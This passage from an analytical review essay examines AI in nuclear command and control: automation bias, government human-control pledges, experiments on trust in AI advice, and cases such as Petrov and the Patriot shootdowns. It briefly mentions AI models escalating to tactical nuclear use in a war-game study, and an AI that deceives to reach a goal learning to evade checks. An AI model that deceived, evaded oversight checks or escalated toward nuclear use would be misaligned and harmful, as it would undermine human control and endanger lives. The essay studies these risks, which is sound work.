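A person remains involved at levels 2 to 4, and Fishberg's main concern there is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to question it. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because people find it hard to stay alert for them.

Human checks can work well when people have evidence that the machine didn't supply. Fishberg's example is a barcode scanner. People are slow at reading barcodes, but they quickly notice when the product on the screen isn't the one in front of them.

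A national leader might have nothing comparable. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to the leader. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but everything the leader knows about the situation comes from the machine.

As a hypothetical example, if a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its operator catches nine out of ten errors, one error in 10,000 cases gets through. If the operator trusts the system and catches only one in ten, about one error in 1,100 cases gets through, which is hardly better than having no operator. A more accurate system could even make the operator worse at catching errors by giving them fewer to learn from.

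Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to, and that their skills may fade as they rely on it. Hays recommends screens that set out the trade-offs between several choices instead of asking for a yes or no. Fishberg suggests having several AI systems challenge one another, much as intelligence agencies use competing analysts, but admits that nobody knows how best to do it. Models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake, so an independent sensor would probably be a better check than a second model.

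### Can a summary steer a decision?

Fishberg asks for much less justification from a level 2 summary than from a level 3 recommendation, because a summary only condenses information and people can trace it to the sources. An example in the Federation of American Scientists report makes this hard to accept. A display might show a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Neither recommends anything, but a president would probably react to them very differently.

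Tracing claims to their sources is also better at exposing made-up claims than omissions. Suppose a program reports that a rival's launchers have left their bases but leaves out that the rival announced an exercise the week before. Every sentence in the summary would be accurate and sourced, but the reader would still be misled. When a leader has only minutes, a summary needs as much scrutiny as a recommendation, which people can at least recognise as advice they can question.

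An AI-written summary used in nuclear planning could also come from outside the nuclear systems. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model for an assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a colleague might later use that assessment in nuclear planning without knowing that a model was involved. Small errors could then spread from one system to the next. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

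A rule requiring warnings on documents written with AI would be sensible and easy to adopt, but it would again raise the problem of defining AI. Lin points out that people in nuclear command almost certainly write reports with autocomplete, which is also AI. If every such report carried a warning, readers would soon ignore the warnings.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025 and said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Congress had declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying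 out a president's order requires positive human action. Britain has promised to keep its weapons under human political control, and France has joined Britain and the United States in a similar statement. Of the five major nuclear powers, only Russia has made no such commitment, although the Federation of American Scientists sees signs that Russian officials hold similar views.

The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so on Fishberg's scale it rules out level 5 and permits every level below it. The word "informing" in the American policy seems to cover warnings and summaries as well, but Lin thinks it is still unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data. SIPRI found in October 2025 that states had no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control".

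According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. It was mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That is only partly reassuring, since intelligence and planning are where Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions without anyone noticing.

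In September 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that the nuclear states had still not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. He proposed a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

Fishberg hopes that clearer terms will make agreements easier, and he would like the taboo on nuclear weapons to extend to AI that nobody can verify. Lin doubts that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command could be enforced, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Formal verification doesn't solve this problem, because checking a proof requires access to the mathematical model behind it, and no government is likely to give a rival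 an exact description of its warning network. For now, a proof can help a government decide whether to trust its own system, but it will do little to reassure other governments.

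## Could AI distort human judgement in a crisis, and are the usual warnings sound?

Even a warning system that engineers have proved correct can mislead its users. Two papers in Ahmed and colleagues take different views of this human side of the problem. Ariel Phuphaphantakarn, in "Sailing Through the Sightless Sense", argues that deterrence will depend on how AI affects the minds of operators and leaders. Philipp Rombach, in "Imagining Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication", thinks experts often worry about the wrong things because they reason from films and Cold War stories.

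### Three ways to misjudge a warning

Phuphaphantakarn starts from a model of situational awareness that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1995. Its three levels are perception (noticing the important things in one's surroundings), comprehension (putting them together to understand the situation) and projection (forecasting what will happen next). For example, a duty officer perceives a track on a screen, comprehends it as a missile in flight and projects where it will land.

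Phuphaphantakarn then describes three ways in which AI could interfere:

- **Illusion risk** is the danger that the system misleads its users, either through its own errors or because an adversary has fed it false data.
- **Scopic regime risk** is the danger that machines collect so much data that people lose track of the situation. Phuphaphantakarn takes the term mainly from studies of military drones, where it covers both what a drone sees and how the institutions that use drones understand them.
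- **Algorithmic anxiety** is the danger that people rush because they expect the enemy to act at machine speed, or fear that their own systems are vulnerable.

A single false alert could involve all three. Suppose that during a crisis a satellite detects sunlight reflected off clouds, and a program labels it as a missile launch. The officers who read the label have a false picture of events. They look for confirmation among hundreds of machine-processed reports, many of them about real but routine troop movements, and miss the one showing that a second satellite detected no launch. The alert reaches a president who believes the enemy's AI can locate most American missiles. The president assumes the attack is real and orders retaliation before radar can show that no missiles are coming.

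A better sensor would have prevented the illusion and a better display might have prevented the overload, but neither would do much about the president's anxiety, which could arise even if the enemy had no such AI. Weapons better protected from attack might help more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

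The weakest part of Phuphaphantakarn's paper is its explanation of hallucinations, the confident but false outputs AI systems sometimes produce. Phuphaphantakarn attributes them partly to AI taking the most efficient route to its goal, even if that means lying. This confuses hallucination with deception. A language model can invent a fact because the words are plausible, without the falsehood serving any goal. Checking its claims against the sources would catch many inventions, but a system that deceived people to reach a goal might also learn to evade the check.

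Phuphaphantakarn groups the recommendations under the acronym SIGHT: systems designed around their users, research on how people and machines interact, guidance documents, respect for human insight, and training that covers stress as well as scenarios. Most of this is general, but one suggestion is pleasingly specific: official guidance should remind officers that they may have more than a millisecond to act. Phuphaphantakarn didn't test the framework with an experiment, so the paper can't show how often people would believe a false alert or ignore a true one.

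### Experiments on advice from AI

The experiment closest to the false alert above comes from an undergraduate thesis. Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of 1 minute 45 seconds. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

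Among people whose AI adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched. The rate was 8.8 percent among people without an adviser and 9.1 percent among those who had seen the adviser make one glaring mistake in an earlier round. The last result is encouraging for Phuphaphantakarn's training proposals, since a single visible failure seems to have removed the effect. But the percentages imply groups of about 35, 34 and 44 people, so the difference is about eight launches. Most participants also had no relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so Tao may partly have measured a willingness to follow any adviser with a good record.

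In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did include human advisers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Overall, the cadets changed their answer about as often when the advice came from a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as when it came from an AI system (6.5 percent). But hearing that the adviser had undergone extensive testing nearly doubled the rate, from 4.6 to 8.5 percent.

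In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. Those figures understate the risk because about half the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they found rates of about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

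They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which would suggest that people distrust machines far more than they overtrust them. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count as rejections rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it must include many rounds in which the cadet was already right.

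There is better evidence of distrust from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments that tested a close replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants were strongly averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the advice reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. A reader of Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The paper also mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

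Other results vary just as widely. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of people making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed, even though its advice was random. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, though, and officers who express caution in a survey might still follow a machine under pressure.

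Whether people trust AI too much or too little depends on the stakes, their training and what they have seen the system do. Trusting it too little isn't always the safer mistake. An officer who doubts the AI could prevent a disaster if it warns of an attack that isn't happening, but could help cause one if it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

None of these experiments tested serving warning officers in a nuclear crisis. A prototype simulation by the European Leadership Network (2026) came a little closer. It combined uncertain information with AI-assisted inputs, and its participants included military advisers.

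Newspapers have paid more attention to an experiment in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, in which AI models played the leaders of rival states and 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons. No human made the decisions, so the results aren't evidence of how people respond to AI advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) attributes the publicity to a story told in films since 1957, in which an intelligent machine gets hold of nuclear weapons.

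### WarGames and a presidential directive

Rombach is concerned that experts tell this story too. Scholars and officials use analogies as shortcuts, he writes, and a comparison that only makes an argument vivid can be mistaken for proof. Repeating an analogy also sets the starting point for a debate. If people start from a doomsday machine, they compare every other use of AI with it and may neglect more likely uses, such as predicting when equipment will fail or combining data from several sensors. Rombach examines four favourite examples.

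In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into an American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer tries to launch real missiles until it learns that nobody can win. Ronald Reagan saw the film and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in was possible. A week later Vessey replied, "The problem is much worse than you think." In 1984 the administration issued a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

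Rombach says the film is a poor guide to present systems because it is about dial-up modems and home computers of the early 1980s, but it is also his best example of fiction doing some good. What frightened audiences most was inaccurate, since the real computers had no authority to launch anything. But the film was right about the weak security, and Reagan sensibly asked someone who could check.

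### Perimeter and its officer

*Dr. Strangelove* (1964) features a Soviet machine that destroys the world automatically after an attack. Writers often compare the machine to Perimeter, a system Soviet engineers developed between 1974 and 1984 to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Rombach, relying on the journalist David Hoffman, writes that the Soviet military considered and rejected a fully automatic system called the Dead Hand. Others use "Dead Hand" as the Western name for Perimeter.

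Perimeter left the last step to an officer in a bunker deep in the Ural Mountains. The officer was to act if three conditions held:

- The Soviet leadership had activated the system.
- The system had lost contact with the political and military leaders.
- Its radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors indicated a nuclear attack.

The officer would then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

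Rombach is right that some specialists wrongly call Perimeter automatic. His footnotes cite five works that do so and nine that describe the system correctly, with one report on both lists. Schwartz and Horowitz make the same mistake in a more recent paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025). They write in the abstract that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, but in the text they describe a semiautonomous one that handed authority to an official. These corrections are useful, but they don't show that the mistake has misled the whole debate, and Rombach himself says that most scholars describe the system accurately.

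Some who describe Perimeter accurately still find it alarming. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that it would bypass the normal chain of command and give a relatively junior officer the power to launch. They acknowledge that it was meant to let Soviet leaders take their time in a crisis, knowing that retaliation was assured. But if the sensors and communications failed together, the officer would have little evidence that the leaders were dead beyond what the system reported. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a machine-learning version could be harder to understand than the old one, which followed fixed rules.

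Rombach also considers automatic launch a distraction because hardly any experts favour it. Schwartz and Horowitz found a reason why a government might. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, accompanied by various Russian threats. They found some, though inconsistent, evidence in all three groups that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. The logic is that nobody could lose their nerve and stop the launch. The nuclear powers' promises of human control make such a system unlikely, but there is still an incentive to build one.

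### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers signalled that five American missiles were on their way. In fact, a satellite's infrared sensor had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds over Montana. Petrov reported a false alarm. He knew the satellite system was new and prone to faults, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites' optical telescopes, a backup to the infrared sensors, hadn't shown any missiles either. Another reason for caution was that, three weeks earlier, Soviet air defences had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down with 269 people on board.

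Rombach questions the popular story that Petrov saved the world single-handed, and thinks the Soviet leadership would probably have waited for confirmation from ground radars, which could have detected real missiles 10 to 15 minutes later. The General Staff also reportedly asked for clarification. The story therefore partly shows the value of a second, independent kind of sensor.

Rombach also suggests that AI combining data from several sensors might have reached Petrov's conclusion. Nobody has tested this, and he also quotes researchers who believe that machine learning would have confirmed the attack. The answer depends on what data the program would have had, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 100,000, and the satellite alert was 1,000 times as likely in an attack as without one. The alert raises the odds to 1 to 100. If a telescope is ten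 times as likely to show nothing when there is no attack, the odds fall to 1 to 1,000. If a count of only five missiles is twenty times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, they fall again, to 1 to 20,000.

A program could do this arithmetic faster than Petrov, and engineers could measure how well the telescopes work. But with no data on nuclear war, a program couldn't learn the starting odds or how many missiles to expect. Petrov filled those gaps with his understanding of war and of a satellite system he didn't trust. The program would probably have been right if its designers had shared his doubts, but wrong if they had trusted the computer's rating that night of the warning as highly reliable.

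Depp and Scharre use Petrov's case to argue that AI often lacks the sort of contextual understanding he had. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Center, say he could overrule his console because he understood how the satellites worked and how they could fail. Rombach is right that Soviet equipment from 1983 can't show how often a modern sensor would err, but neither argument depends on such an estimate. An officer today could find a neural network much harder to second-guess than Petrov's system.

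### The Patriot shootdowns

The two friendly-fire incidents Scharre raised at the CSIS debate happened in the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003. On 24 March an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado for an Iraqi missile. The system that should have identified the plane as friendly was faulty or switched off, and the crew trusted the Patriot and authorised the shot. Commanders then put all Patriot launchers on standby. On 2 April electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and somebody switched a battery from standby to ready, which under the new procedure amounted to an order to fire. The battery shot down an American F/A-18.

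Rombach accepts that the crews were poorly trained and trusted the system too much. He objects to using the incidents as a general argument against AI, especially the claim that such systems are bound to fail for lack of training data, because air defences have since collected plenty of data over Ukraine, Israel and the Strait of Hormuz. He also lists airliners that people shot down by mistake, and asks how AI could prevent such errors. One especially strong example is the Iranian airliner destroyed by the USS Vincennes in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

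The age of the Patriot's hardware has little bearing on the lesson about overtrust, because the crews' mistake was to trust the machine without understanding it. More data should make the machine more accurate, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Tao's participants likewise followed the bad advice mainly when the adviser had been right before.

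Depp and Scharre discuss Perimeter, Petrov and the Patriots, but they also think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. They ask whether two separately trained algorithms should have to agree before anyone acts on a warning, and how much of the raw data a person should review. These are the narrower technical questions that Rombach wants experts to discuss.

### Do the stories crowd out likelier dangers?

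Rombach doesn't count how often writers use these examples or compare their conclusions with those of writers who avoid them. There is some evidence that the debate is pessimistic. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin used an AI chatbot in February 2025 to search for work published since 2022, and got several hundred results. He judged the sentiment to be predominantly negative, leaving aside the views of the US military and uses in arms control. But he attributes the pessimism to concerns about stability and accidental escalation, which need not come from films like *Dr. Strangelove*.

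The AI Frontiers article supports Rombach more directly. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of them for nuclear decisions, and argues that fear of machines launching missiles draws attention away from arms races, miscalculation and haste. The last two are close to the risks Phuphaphantakarn describes. Rombach doubts that new technology shortens the time to react, but the article argues that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could leave leaders with less than ten minutes. Although it criticises nuclear fiction, the article uses a film, *A House of Dynamite* (2025), to convey how short the usual warning time is.

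Despite their different subjects, Phuphaphantakarn and Rombach both think that insisting on a human in the loop is not enough. Both are more interested in how people and machines work together, which makes design and training central. Phuphaphantakarn's risks could easily arise in sensor fusion, which Rombach would rather discuss. A single combined verdict could hide a conflicting reading, such as the blank telescope that helped Petrov decide. Engineers could show each sensor's reading beside the verdict, and researchers could use Tao's method on serving warning officers to test whether that helps them catch a false alarm.
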